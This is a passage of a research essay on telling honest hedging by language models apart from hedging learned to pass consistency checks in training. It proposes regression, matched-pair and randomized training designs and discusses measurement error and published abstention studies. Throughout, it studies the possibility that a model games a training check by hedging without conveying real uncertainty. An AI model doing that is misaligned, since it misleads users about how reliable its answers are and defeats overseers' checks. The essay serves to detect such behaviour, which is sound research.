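A tester can group questions by exposure to consistency checks and by difficulty, measured independently of the model's hedges, then compare how often the model hedges in each group. If hedges follow difficulty, the hedging rate should vary with difficulty among questions with similar exposure. If they follow exposure, it should vary with exposure among questions of similar difficulty.

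### What each explanation predicts

Let $h(u, e)$ be the share of questions on which a model hedges, where $u$ is its uncertainty and $e$ is 1 for exposed questions and 0 for unexposed ones. If the model hedges honestly, $h$ rises with $u$ and exposure makes no difference:

$$h(u, 1) = h(u, 0) \quad \text{for every } u.$$

Both groups would then fall on a single curve in a plot of hedging against uncertainty. Their overall hedging rates could still differ a lot, because one group may contain more questions that the model is unsure about.

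Check-driven hedging predicts two curves, with $h(u, 1)$ above $h(u, 0)$ at least where the model is uncertain enough to benefit from hedging. In the purest case the lower curve is flat, and the model names a television station without qualification however unsure it is. A real model could also hedge honestly on all questions and add extra hedges on exposed ones, which would give two rising curves with a gap between them. It is therefore useful to measure the size of the gap.

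Without that gap, unhedged answers to hard, unexposed questions are weak evidence, because language models often answer without hedging anyway. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) measured unprompted hedges and found them in 24.7% of the models' wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones. An unhedged wrong answer about a television station may therefore be ordinary overconfidence.

Hedging equally often with and without exposure to consistency checks doesn't prove that a model hedges honestly either. A model that hedges on a random fifth of all questions shows no effect of exposure, but its hedges don't help the user judge which answers are less reliable. Honest hedging must become more frequent as questions get harder and must not depend on exposure to checks.

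### Two invented models

The figures in this example are invented. A tester has 1,000 exposed questions, 70% of them hard, and 1,000 unexposed questions, 30% of them hard. The table shows how often two models hedge.

| | Exposed, easy | Exposed, hard | Unexposed, easy | Unexposed, hard | All exposed | All unexposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% | 38% | 22% |
| Model B | 40% | 60% | 5% | 15% | 54% | 8% |

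Model A's overall rates come from the mix of questions:

$$0.3 \times 10\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 38\%, \qquad 0.7 \times 10\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 22\%.$$

A hedges more on exposed questions only because more of them are hard. Exposed questions account for 380 of its 600 hedges, and its overall hedging rate is 16 points higher on them than on unexposed questions. That gap makes A seem to hedge where it is checked, but it disappears when the tester compares exposed and unexposed questions of the same difficulty.

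Model B still hedges more on exposed questions than on unexposed ones, by 35 points when the questions are easy and 45 when they are hard. If half the questions in both the exposed and unexposed groups were hard, B would hedge on 50% of the exposed questions and 10% of the unexposed ones, a gap of 40 points. Its raw gap is 46 points, so the difference in difficulty explains only 6 of them.

B's gap is so large that a few dozen questions in each cell would reveal it. Detecting a smaller gap takes far more data. A tester needs about 1,100 questions in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 25% and 20% at the usual 5% significance level.

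### The regression

Most difficulty measures have more than two levels, so a tester would normally fit a regression instead of a table:

$$\Pr(\text{hedge}) = b_0 + b_D D + b_E E + b_{DE} D E.$$

$D$ is difficulty and $E$ is exposure. In the invented example, $D$ is 0 for easy questions and 1 for hard ones, and $E$ is 0 for unexposed questions and 1 for exposed ones. The example's coefficients, in percentage points, are as follows.

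| Coefficient | What it measures | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | Hedging on easy unexposed questions | 10 | 5 |
| $b_D$ | Increase from easy to hard unexposed questions | 40 | 10 |
| $b_E$ | Gap between exposed and unexposed easy questions | 0 | 35 |
| $b_{DE}$ | How much wider the gap is on hard questions | 0 | 10 |

If hedging is honest, $b_D$ should be positive and both $b_E$ and $b_{DE}$ should be zero. If checks drive the hedging, the gap, $b_E + b_{DE}D$, should be nonzero at some level of difficulty, but $b_E$ may still be zero because it measures the gap only where $D$ is 0. For example, a model that rarely contradicts itself on easy questions would gain little from hedging on them, so it could have a $b_E$ of 0 and a $b_{DE}$ of 30. The tester should therefore test the two coefficients together and report the gap at several levels of difficulty.

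A straight line can predict rates below 0% or above 100%, so researchers often use a logistic regression instead, which models the log-odds of a hedge, $\ln(p/(1-p))$. For Model B, this changes the sign of the interaction. The exposure coefficient is 2.54, and the interaction coefficient is −0.40 because a rise from 5% to 15% is a larger step in log-odds than a rise from 40% to 60%. The effect of exposure therefore grows with difficulty when measured in percentage points but shrinks when measured in log-odds. Reporting the predicted hedging rates avoids this confusion.

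No published study appears to have compared hedging on questions of equal difficulty that differ in their exposure to consistency checks. The closest is probably *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), which gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four possible answers, first without and then with an option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions in the second round. The study fitted a logistic regression of abstention on confidence and difficulty, with no term for exposure. GPT-4o's confidence in the first round predicted abstention well, and difficulty added little once the regression included confidence ($p = 0.053$).

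They also added ten variables that summarize each question's topic and wording, and confidence had about ten times the effect of the strongest of these. This is some evidence against abstention based on surface features. But every question was short and factual, with four options, so the features that would make some questions more exposed to consistency checks than others hardly varied. The difficulty score also came from 20 further runs of GPT-4o itself, not from other solvers.

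The study's results can still be used to express an exposure effect as a change in the confidence a model needs before it answers. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%, and the coefficient for confidence was −4.87. If exposure had a coefficient of 0.5 in a similar regression, the threshold would shift by $0.5/4.87$, or about 10 points. The model would then need about 87% confidence to be as willing to answer an exposed question as an unexposed one at 77%.

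Kumaran and colleagues measured confidence in a round with no option to abstain, so the abstentions couldn't affect it. A study of consistency training needs to measure confidence in a copy of the model from before that training. The training might lower the model's confidence on exposed questions, and the lower confidence might cause the hedges. In that case, a regression that controlled for confidence measured after training would find no effect of exposure, even though the checks had caused every extra hedge.

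Researchers with access to a model's internal states can try to separate a loss of confidence from a change in the threshold. Kumaran and colleagues did this in Gemma 3 27B by adding a "high confidence" or "low confidence" direction to its activations. Abstention ranged from 66.5% at the strongest low-confidence setting to 7.0% at the strongest high-confidence one. They attributed about 67% of the effect to changes in confidence and 26% to changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision. However, they built the direction from the difference between the model's confidence in its best answer and its confidence in abstaining. The direction may therefore act partly on abstention itself, in which case these percentages would not cleanly separate the two effects.

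### How a noisy difficulty measure creates a false exposure effect

Holding difficulty fixed works only if the tester can measure it well. Suppose the tester gives a random 20% of the questions in the invented example the wrong difficulty label. Then 90% of the exposed questions labelled hard really are hard, but only 63% of the unexposed questions labelled hard are, because the unexposed group has fewer hard questions and more easy ones to mislabel.

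Model A then hedges on 46% of exposed questions labelled hard and 35% of unexposed questions labelled hard. For questions labelled easy, it hedges on 25% of the exposed ones and 14% of the unexposed ones. The tester finds a gap of about 11 points at both levels, although exposure has no effect on A's hedging.

Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, analyse this problem in general. In their example, hot weather increases both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for recorded temperature removes the link between the two, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt removes only part of it, because the ratings are a noisy measure of temperature. With the ratings as the control, the false link remained statistically significant in 92% of 10,000 simulations of 120 days each.

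The same thing happens with hedging. Let $H$ be hedging, $D$ true difficulty, $E$ exposure and $M$ the measured difficulty, each scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. Assume the following:

- Hedging equals true difficulty ($H = D$), so exposure has no effect.
- Exposure has a correlation of $\rho = 0.4$ with true difficulty.
- The measure has a reliability of $\alpha = 0.6$, meaning that 60% of its variance reflects true difficulty and the rest is random error.

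The measure's correlation with true difficulty is then $\sqrt{0.6} = 0.775$. Because hedging equals difficulty here, the three correlations that the tester sees are

$$r_{HE} = 0.4, \qquad r_{HM} = 0.775, \qquad r_{EM} = 0.4 \times 0.775 = 0.310.$$

In a regression of $H$ on $M$ and $E$, the standardized coefficient for exposure is

$$\beta_E = \frac{r_{HE} - r_{HM}\,r_{EM}}{1 - r_{EM}^2} = \frac{0.4 - 0.24}{1 - 0.096} \approx 0.18.$$

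It should be zero. In general, the false coefficient is

$$\beta_E = \frac{\rho(1 - \alpha)}{1 - \alpha\rho^2},$$

which disappears only if the measure is perfect or exposure is unrelated to difficulty.

If exposed questions are easier, $\rho$ is −0.4 and the coefficient becomes −0.18. The noise then makes exposure seem to reduce hedging and would cancel a real effect of 0.18. Exposed questions could easily be the easier ones, since yes-or-no questions have clean negations and a guess answers half of them correctly. A tester who doesn't know whether exposed questions are harder or easier can't tell whether the noise is creating an effect or hiding one.

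Bao and colleagues split their eight reference models in half, and the two halves had exactly the same error rate on only 46% of the HARP mathematics problems and 55% of the E2H-AMC problems. The estimated reliability for all eight models together is 0.63 on HARP and 0.90 on E2H-AMC. With $\rho = 0.4$, the false coefficient would be about 0.16 on HARP and 0.05 on E2H-AMC.

These figures assume that honest hedging follows population difficulty. If it follows the model's own uncertainty instead, controlling for population difficulty would not fully control for that uncertainty, even if population difficulty were measured without error. If the correlation between population difficulty and the model's uncertainty were 0.55, population difficulty would act like a measure with a reliability of $0.55^2 = 0.30$, and the false coefficient would be 0.29.

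A larger sample makes the false coefficient more likely to look like a real effect. Suppose hedging has a more realistic correlation of 0.3 with true difficulty, so the false coefficient is only 0.053. This is about one standard error with 500 questions, which would usually go unnoticed, but about five with 10,000 questions, which would look like a firm result. In one case Westfall and Yarkoni calculated, with 3,000 observations and correlations of 0.3, a variable with no effect of its own appeared significant 48% of the time when the reliability was 0.4 and 16% of the time when it was 0.8.

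### Correcting for the noise

Averaging several measures of difficulty makes the control more reliable. If each measure has a reliability of 0.6 and their errors are independent, the average of two has a reliability of 0.75 and the average of four has 0.86. The false coefficient falls from 0.18 with one measure to 0.11 with two and 0.07 with four. Models tend to make the same mistakes, though, so averaging four panels of models would help less. Combining model error rates with human solve rates should make the errors more independent, provided both measure the same kind of difficulty.

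A tester can also correct the calculation for measurement error. In the example, dividing $r_{HM}$ and $r_{EM}$ by $\sqrt{0.6}$ recovers the correlations with true difficulty, 1 and 0.4. The numerator of the exposure coefficient becomes $0.4 - 1 \times 0.4 = 0$, so the false effect disappears. Structural equation models generalize this correction. In these models, difficulty is a hidden variable and each measure is a noisy reading of it, and the tester estimates the measures' reliabilities along with the effects.

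Westfall and Yarkoni tried both methods on personality data from 604 adults who had completed two questionnaires. For three traits, including extraversion, researchers believe both questionnaires measure the same thing, so neither should predict behaviour once the analysis accounts for the other. Both often still predicted it in ordinary regression, but almost never in the structural equation models.

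The correction makes estimates less certain. In the researchers' simulations with a strong confounder, detecting a partial correlation of 0.1 with 80% power required about 800 observations when the control was measured perfectly, about 1,600 when its reliability was 0.8, and tens of thousands when its reliability was 0.4.

If the tester has only one difficulty measure, the data can't show how reliable it is. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities. For this simple regression, there is also a formula for the reliability at which the exposure effect would vanish:

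$$\alpha^* = \frac{r_{HM}\,r_{EM}}{r_{HE}}.$$

In the example above, $\alpha^*$ is $0.24/0.4 = 0.6$, the true reliability, so noise can explain the whole effect. If hedging instead had a correlation of 0.4 with exposure and 0.3 with measured difficulty, and exposure and measured difficulty had a correlation of 0.3, $\alpha^*$ would be $0.09/0.4 = 0.225$. Noise could then explain the effect only if more than three quarters of the variance in measured difficulty were due to error.

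All these remedies assume that the errors are unrelated to exposure. They don't remove the bias of a rater that underestimates short yes-or-no questions.

### Matched question pairs

A tester can avoid some of these problems by comparing two families of questions that are alike in almost everything except exposure, because the developer checked only one family in training. For example, a developer might check comparisons of mountain heights but not of river lengths. "Is Makalu higher than Lhotse?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Dnieper?" have the same form and the same possible answers, and can be negated equally cleanly.

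The tester would first take a copy of the model from before consistency training and ask it each question 20 times, requiring a definite answer. They could then pair a mountain question whose answers split 12 to 8 with a river question whose answers split about the same way. Next, the tester would put both questions to the trained model and have someone who doesn't know which family was checked grade the replies.

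*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) used a language model to check pairs of this kind, though for a different purpose. Some pairs contrasted a clear question with an ambiguous one, and others a real person or thing with an invented one. The language model had to confirm that the two questions differed only in the intended way, such as a missing qualifier or a changed name. A similar check could catch a river question that is more obscure or more awkwardly worded than its partner.

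Only pairs in which the model hedges on one question and not the other provide evidence about exposure. If the model hedges on only the mountain question in 60 of 400 pairs and on only the river question in 20, the difference in hedging rates is 40 out of 400, or 10 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.2 points.

Matching questions on a noisy measure of difficulty leaves some of the original difference. If the mountain questions are harder on average and the measure has a reliability of 0.6 within each family, the matched questions still differ by 40% of the original gap in difficulty. Choosing families with similar average difficulty is therefore better than searching two very different families for questions with matching scores. The two families may also differ in ways that the tester didn't think to match.

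### Random assignment in training

A developer can deal with unknown differences by choosing at random which families to check. The experiment would run as follows:

1. Divide the training questions into families, such as birth dates, mountain heights and election results, and set aside some questions from each family for testing.
2. Record how often the model hedges on the test questions before consistency training.
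3. Assign half the families at random to be checked and leave the other half unchecked.
4. Train on all the families, with the same number of questions and the same other rewards, but apply the consistency reward only to the checked ones.
5. Measure the change in hedging on the test questions and compare the two halves.

The question families to be checked are chosen at random, so they are no harder on average than the others. The comparison therefore doesn't need a measure of difficulty, although including one would make the estimate more precise. If the model hedges honestly, its hedging should change by the same amount in the checked and unchecked halves, unless the consistency reward makes it more or less certain of its answers. Measuring the model's accuracy and how much its definite answers vary can help detect such a change in certainty.

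The number of families matters more than the number of questions. If there are 40 families, 20 in each half, and the change in hedging has a standard deviation of 10 points across families, the standard error of the comparison is about 3.2 points. The experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 9 points, however many questions each family contains.

Hedging could also spread from checked families to unchecked ones. If a model learns to hedge on mountains and then hedges on rivers too, comparing the two will understate the effect of the checks. Training another copy of the model without any consistency reward would reveal this, because the main model would hedge more on rivers than the copy would. The developer should also repeat the experiment with new random assignments, since training runs with identical settings can end very differently.

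This could fit into a recent training method. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to revise GPT-5.1's forecasts. For each question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a negation, a chain of questions in which each implies the next, and sometimes a full set of alternative outcomes. The training gave about equal weight to penalties for inconsistency, inaccuracy and large departures from GPT-5.1's original forecasts.

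Nearly every question in this set-up could be exposed to a negation check. A language model approved 1,580 of 1,581 negations of the test questions, and the researchers found no errors in a sample of 50. The developer could therefore choose at random which questions face the check, by removing the consistency penalty for half the families and keeping the other two penalties. Training would also take fairly little compute, because Yuan and colleagues adjusted a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

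In their published results, the squared error on negation pairs fell by 89%, and the average Brier score improved from 0.152 to 0.138. A forecaster that always said 50% would score 0.25, so the forecasts don't seem to have moved toward 50% in general. But these averages could hide extra hedging on some questions, and the researchers don't compare checked questions with unchecked ones. The accuracy penalty also discourages needless hedges, so a randomized experiment with this method could find no hedging caused by the checks even if training on consistency alone would produce plenty. The experiment should therefore include some runs without the accuracy penalty.

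*Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) offers another possible starting point. It trains models to judge whether a case breaks a set of rules, and rewards them when their overall verdict fits the answers that a frozen copy of the original model gave on each rule separately. Because the copy is frozen, the trained model's later hedges can't affect those answers. But there are only two answers per rule, which is too few to measure uncertainty.

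### Varying how often checks run

The developer can randomly assign each family a check frequency, such as 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of its questions, instead of just making it checked or unchecked. If checks cause the hedging, families checked more often should end up with more hedging.

The increase need not be steady. If a model would say yes to a question with probability $s$, a hedge that always passes a paraphrase check gains $2s(1-s)$ each time the check runs. If the check covers a share $\pi$ of the questions and each hedge costs $c$, hedging pays only when

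$$\pi > \frac{c}{2s(1-s)}.$$

With a hedging penalty of 0.15, a model that would say yes to a question 60% of the time gains from hedging once checks cover more than 31% of the questions. If it would say yes 90% of the time, coverage has to exceed 83%. When coverage is below 30%, the model doesn't gain from hedging on any question, so an experiment that compared only 5%, 10% and 20% coverage could miss check-driven hedging. The formula also predicts that as checks become more frequent, hedging should begin on the most uncertain questions and then spread to more certain ones, which would be hard to explain otherwise.

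Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for wrong answers, which is a useful precedent for varying the frequency of consistency checks. Their experiment also shows what can go wrong, because the model with the highest penalty abstained on everything. If a model trained at one frequency hedges on everything or starts answering everything confidently, hedging may not rise smoothly with frequency even though the checks caused it.

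### Using checks that accept or reject hedges

A model might hedge more on checked questions because hedges pass the checks, or because seeing many related versions of a question makes it more cautious. To separate these possibilities, a developer can train two copies of a model on the same base questions, one with hedge-tolerant checks such as NEGATION and the other with hedge-penalizing checks such as COND.

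If the model hedges because hedged answers pass the consistency checks, the copy trained with checks that accept hedges should hedge more than the other copy. If training on related questions makes the model more cautious in general, both copies should hedge more. Both copies must be trained on the same number of related questions and receive consistency rewards of similar size, or the comparison will also reflect those differences.

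The checks that penalize hedging need careful wording. In the COND check from Paleka and colleagues, the word "and" prompts a model to multiply probabilities, so a model that gives every event an independent 50% chance still passes.

The developer can remove this clue by choosing events where one contains the other. Let $A$ be Argentina reaching the World Cup final and $B$ be Argentina winning the tournament. Winning requires reaching the final, so "$A$ and $B$" is the same as $B$. The three questions become whether Argentina will reach the final, whether it will win the tournament if it does, and whether it will win the tournament. A model that answers 50% to all three fails, because $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. To pass with a less obvious hedge such as 50%, 50% and 25%, it has to recognize how the events are related.

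Existing results broken down by type of check can rule out some simple explanations. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) compared Qwen3-8B before and after reinforcement learning on forecasting questions. Average violations fell by 33% on PARAPHRASE, 67% on CONSEQUENCE and 75% on AND, but consistency on NEGATION got worse. A forecaster that had moved all its answers towards 50% would have improved on NEGATION too. But the comparison wasn't designed to study hedging, and it can't show whether the model hedged more on some kinds of question than on others.

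### What an outsider can run

The designs need different kinds of access.

| Design | What it needs | Who can run it |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | Hedges, independent difficulty scores and a measure of exposure | Anyone, but exposure is a guess without training records |
| Matched pairs | Knowledge of which families training checked, and ideally an earlier copy of the model | Outsiders, if the developer has published these |
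| Random assignment, varied frequency or different checks | Control over training | The developer, or outsiders training an open model themselves |

An outsider who trains an open model can show that consistency checks can cause hedging. That doesn't show that they caused it in a particular commercial model, which may have been trained with different checks or rewards, or with neither. Only the developer can run the experiment on that model, but it could let an outside auditor choose the random assignment and grade the answers.

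An outsider can at least compare versions of a released model. Suppose hedging rose from 12% to 30% on questions that look exposed to consistency checks, and from 10% to 13% on questions that don't. The first increase is 15 points larger than the second. Subtracting the earlier rates removes any fixed difference between the groups, such as one caused by the answer format, but not the effects of other training changes that affected one group more than the other.

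Public test sets can supply some of the questions. *AbstentionBench* (2025) collects 20 datasets for testing whether models abstain when they should. But its results show why a tester shouldn't treat one dataset as exposed to consistency checks and another as unexposed. More accurate models tended to be better at abstaining on math problems with missing information, but worse at it on questions about events after their training data ended. If the relationship between accuracy and abstention can reverse between datasets, a difference in abstention between two datasets may have nothing to do with consistency checks.

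Asking a model why it hedged probably won't show which explanation is right. In a study by Mohamadi and colleagues, 59% of the models' explanations for abstaining were about time or effort, with phrases such as "Given the time constraints", and 23% were about the puzzle being too hard. The explanations looked similar whether the model had avoided a mistake by abstaining or had given up on a puzzle that models trained with lower penalties often solved. The size of the penalty clearly affected how often these models abstained, but a reader couldn't have learned that from their explanations.

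## Does the pattern show optimization against the check?

Suppose a tester finds that a model hedges more on exposed questions than on unexposed ones about which it is equally unsure. The argument that consistency checks caused the extra hedges needs four premises:

1. At equal uncertainty, the model hedges more often on exposed questions.
2. Honest uncertainty would not produce this difference.
3. Training rewarded the model for passing the checks.
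4. No other cause explains the difference as well.

If all four hold, the checks probably shaped the hedging. They may have improved it by getting the model to express uncertainty that it used to leave out. Optimization against the check is the narrower claim that hedging raised the model's score without making its answers more informative about either the world or the model's own uncertainty.

### Equal uncertainty about which question?

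A regression or a randomized experiment can test the first premise, as long as the measure of uncertainty comes from a copy of the model saved before consistency training. But a check involves at least two questions, and the model's uncertainty may be low on one and high on the other.

Suppose the earlier copy answers yes to "Was Mark Bils born before 1960?" in 19 of 20 replies, but splits 10 to 10 between yes and no on "Was Mark Bils born in 1960 or later?" After training, the model answers "hard to say" to both. The hedge will look needless to a tester who measured the earlier copy's uncertainty only on the first wording, but justified to one who measured it only on the second. It is safest to measure uncertainty on both wordings and accept the premise only if the extra hedging remains under either measure.

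### Checks that teach a model what it doesn't know

There is a serious alternative to the second premise, which we can call taught honesty. Before consistency training, a model might answer yes to the Bils question in 12 of 20 replies and no in the other 8, without ever mentioning doubt. A paraphrase check penalizes these contradictions, and the model learns to say that it isn't sure. No check covers television stations, so the model keeps naming them confidently. The tester then finds extra hedges on the questions exposed to checks, but every new hedge is true, and the fault lies in the confident answers about stations.

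If training taught the model to be honest, then among questions exposed to consistency checks, its hedges should follow difficulty, and the answers it still commits to should become more accurate. Both effects appeared when Mohamadi and colleagues penalized wrong answers to logic puzzles. Their penalized models typically abstained on 5–15% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. About two thirds of the puzzles were easy, so the model trained with a penalty of 1 still answered about 73% overall. Fewer than 3% of those answers were wrong, compared with about 15% without the penalty.

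*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar effect from rewarding "I don't know". A moderate reward cut wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. Both experiments graded answers against the truth, so they show how models behave when taught honesty, but not that a consistency check can teach it.

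The accuracy test can distinguish random hedging from hedging on hard questions. Suppose the earlier copy got 700 of 1,000 exposed questions right when it had to answer, and the trained model hedges on 300 of the 1,000. If it hedges at random, the remaining answers are still 70% accurate. If it hedges on 300 questions that it could only guess at, with a 50% success rate, it avoids 150 of its 300 mistakes and gets 550 of the remaining 700 questions right, or 79%.

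But a model that hedged only to score well on the check would also reach 79%, because hedging helps most on a paraphrase check when the model is guessing. The test can therefore detect blanket hedging triggered by the form of a question, but it can't distinguish honest hedging the model was taught from hedging that is driven by the check and also follows uncertainty.

The strength of the hedge gives some further evidence. A negation check accepts probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for a claim and its negation as readily as 0.5 and 0.5, so a model can pass it without hedging on answers it has good grounds to favour. If the earlier copy was right about 90% of the time when it gave an answer a probability of 0.9, and the trained model now says "perhaps 50%" for such an answer, the new answer is less confident than the earlier copy's accuracy supports. This comparison works only when the model gives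 a number or its wording implies one, since a phrase like "hard to say" could fit either probability.

Negated questions offer a clearer test. Some models overlook the "not" and contradict their own correct, confident answers to the original questions. A model could avoid the contradiction by hedging on both versions, but an honest model would have no reason to hedge on the original, which it can already answer. Many such hedges would be evidence against the explanation that training taught the model to be honest.

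A tester could also look for hedges on questions that aren't exposed to consistency checks, such as those about television stations. We might expect a model that had learned to notice its own doubts to hedge on these too. If it doesn't, it may still have learned to notice its doubts, but only on a narrow range of questions. The gains in Dragonevskiy's experiments seemed to depend on vocabulary, and honest hedging could too.

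### What training has to have rewarded

The third premise requires that a developer used consistency checks that accepted hedges, and that the reward for passing them exceeded whatever the model lost by hedging. If the developer scored "hard to say" as a failure, or rewarded a correct answer more than a matching pair, training discouraged hedging. Only the training records can show how the developer scored hedges and answers.

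A model can also look evasive on a check that wasn't used in its training, as Qwen2.5-3B did in Mohammad and Hasan's experiment. A developer should therefore look at when the hedging began. If hedges were already common before the checks started, the checks can't have caused them, but may have kept other training from removing them.

Selection can also happen outside the training run. Suppose a developer uses consistency checks only for evaluation, trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the highest score. If most of the checks tolerate hedging, the released version may hedge more than the average of the ten, even though the checks never changed its weights. The third premise should cover this case, which a search of the reward records alone would miss.

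### "Abstention Inflation" on true/false questions

The strongest objection to the fourth premise concerns the format of the questions. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three commercial models true/false logic questions, 500 from FOLIO and 500 from FLD, a set of computer-generated deductions. Every question had a definite answer. The models first had only "True" and "False" as options, then "Unknown" as well. Adding "Unknown" cut accuracy by 19.8 points on average, and the models abstained on 34.5% of the questions, an effect the researchers call Abstention Inflation.

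The table gives each model's results. The last column is calculated from the others by dividing the accuracy with "Unknown" by the share of questions the model answered.

| Model and questions | Accuracy without "Unknown" | Accuracy with "Unknown" | Abstained | Accuracy of committed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FLD | 78.4% | 53.0% | 42.4% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FOLIO | 87.0% | 75.4% | 19.4% | 94% |
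| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 61.9% | 23.2% | 69.4% | 76% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FOLIO | 84.2% | 72.0% | 22.2% | 93% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FLD | 76.5% | 54.1% | 38.6% | 88% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, FOLIO | 88.0% | 79.2% | 15.4% | 94% |

The same option had little effect on four-option questions about science, medicine, general knowledge and reasoning. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average, and no model abstained on more than 7.4% of the questions in any of the four sets.

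Ling and colleagues then returned to the true/false questions on which the models had abstained and made them choose true or false. They were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model either knows the answer or guesses, and it knows a share $\alpha$ of them, then

$$0.66 = \alpha + \frac{1 - \alpha}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \quad \alpha = 0.32.$$

On that assumption, about a third of the abstentions were on questions that the model could answer. This isn't a strict lower bound, as the researchers claim, because a model that was 66% sure of every answer would get the same score without fully knowing any of them. Whether that model should abstain depends on the penalty for a mistake. If a wrong answer loses twice as much as a right one earns, a model should answer only when it is more than 67% sure, so abstaining at 66% would be reasonable.

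The results also varied a lot. GPT-5.4-nano had by far the largest drop in accuracy, 38.7 points on FLD, and the paper presents this as its clearest case against genuine uncertainty. But when the model had to answer the FLD questions it had skipped, its accuracy was only 52.5%, statistically indistinguishable from guessing, so most of those abstentions may have been justified.

Other results also suggest that the models weren't choosing "Unknown" indiscriminately. They chose it 85.1% of the time on questions whose premises don't settle the answer. They abstained more on FLD questions that needed more steps of deduction (a rank correlation of 0.32), although abstention could exceed 20% even on those with one to three steps. In all six rows of the table, the committed answers were more accurate than the model's answers when "Unknown" wasn't an option. So hedges triggered by a format can follow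 difficulty and raise the accuracy of committed answers, the two patterns expected of taught honesty.

To find out what triggered the abstentions, the researchers replaced "Unknown" with the random words "Triangular" and "Cerulean". The models chose these words almost as often, and one model's output described "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. The researchers concluded that the extra option itself triggered the abstentions. But the instructions still asked whether each statement was "true, false, or undetermined" (or "uncertain", for FOLIO), which could have indicated what the third option was for. The original version without "Unknown" had no such phrase, so the main comparison changed the instructions as well as the options. The four-option prompts added "Unknown" without mentioning undetermined answers.

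A larger problem is that the two question formats also differ in subject matter. All the true/false questions tested deduction, where "undetermined" is a standard answer, while most of the four-option questions tested knowledge. One four-option set, LogiQA, also tests reasoning and was hard for the models, yet they abstained on only 3.6% to 7.4% of it. This is some evidence that format matters, but it isn't conclusive, because LogiQA uses passages from civil-service exams instead of formal deductions. Relabelling the true/false options as A, B and C changed little, but it kept the same three choices and the same subject. A cleaner experiment would put the same facts into both formats, with the same instructions about unknown answers.

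The study also has smaller limits. When making the models choose, the researchers also told them that the question could be reasoned out and that they should pay more attention, which may have raised the 66%. The three models ran on their supplier's own hardware, where, according to the researchers, the models performed very differently from the public versions.

The paper also claims that the correct answer remains in the model's reasoning and that the model's later layers override it. The evidence for this is weak, because a separate classifier labeled 40.6% of the written reasoning behind the abstentions as supporting the right answer and nearly as much, 37.4%, as supporting the opposite.

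Ordinary training can make a model abstain more when the format allows it, without any known reward for consistency. In the small open model Olmo-3-7B, adding an "unknown" option raised the score for that answer most in the version trained on example conversations, less in the base model and hardly at all in a version trained by reinforcement learning alone. Among Google's Gemma models, instruction tuning increased abstention in the two smaller sizes but made little difference in the two larger ones.

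True/false questions are also the easiest to negate. If a tester treated Ling and colleagues' true/false questions as exposed and their four-option questions as unexposed, the tester would find a 32-point gap in abstention (34.5% versus about 2.3%), although nothing in the paper suggests that these models were trained on consistency checks. Comparing yes-or-no questions that were checked during training with ones that weren't would remove much of this problem. The tester should also ask the questions without offering "Unknown", because Ling and colleagues studied models that chose that option when it was offered, and a model that says "hard to say" unprompted may be doing something else.

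### Hedges learned by topic

Models can also learn to hedge on a particular subject. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026) describes an example. When asked about its own experiences, the model often gave replies such as "I genuinely don't know what I am". Anthropic looked for the source with influence functions, which estimate how much individual training examples contributed to a given output. The search often returned material about Claude's character, specifically about uncertainty over whether models are conscious or have experiences.

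Anthropic considers some of this hedging appropriate, because the model probably can't observe its own states reliably. But in the card it also calls the model's attraction to the topic excessive and sometimes "overly performative". So some hedges may be both justified and a product of training, while others overstate the uncertainty.

Anthropic intended some of this. The forum post *Is Claude's genuine uncertainty performative?* quotes an interview in which Kyle Fish of Anthropic said the company wanted Claude to answer such questions with uncertainty that reflected the company's own. The post contrasts a model that expresses uncertainty because training rewarded it with one that considers the arguments and ends up uncertain, though both could give identical replies. The author suspects Claude is the first kind, but says only a fuller account of its training would settle the question.

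The hedging seems to have continued in later models. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi summarizes Anthropic's assessment of that model, in which the model called its self-reports unreliable 97% of the time and still hedged often on such subjects.

"Are you conscious?" looks like a question exposed to consistency checks. It takes a yes or no, a tester can easily write an apparent opposite, and nobody has an answer key. An outsider who scored exposure by a question's form could therefore mistake hedging that the model learned for this topic for an effect of the checks. The same could happen with other topics. If a developer taught a model to be cautious about medicine and also ran most of its consistency checks on medical questions, either cause could explain extra hedging on those questions.

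A tester can separate hedging learned by topic from hedging learned to pass consistency checks by changing a question's form while keeping its topic. Hedging learned by topic should also appear in answers to open questions that no negation check could cover. Mythos Preview fits this description. When Anthropic let two copies of the model talk freely, half of the 200 conversations centred on uncertainty, with no yes-or-no question to prompt it. The influence functions are weaker evidence because they often pick out training text on the same subject as the output, and they don't show that the hedges would disappear if Anthropic removed that text.

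Ordinary training can also change hedging on some kinds of question more than others. *AbstentionBench* compared an open model after successive stages of training. Training improved abstention overall but not on questions with missing context, and the last stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers, reduced abstention. If a model hedges more on one kind of question from one release to the next, the cause could therefore be a change unrelated to consistency.

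### How much the pattern should change a tester's mind

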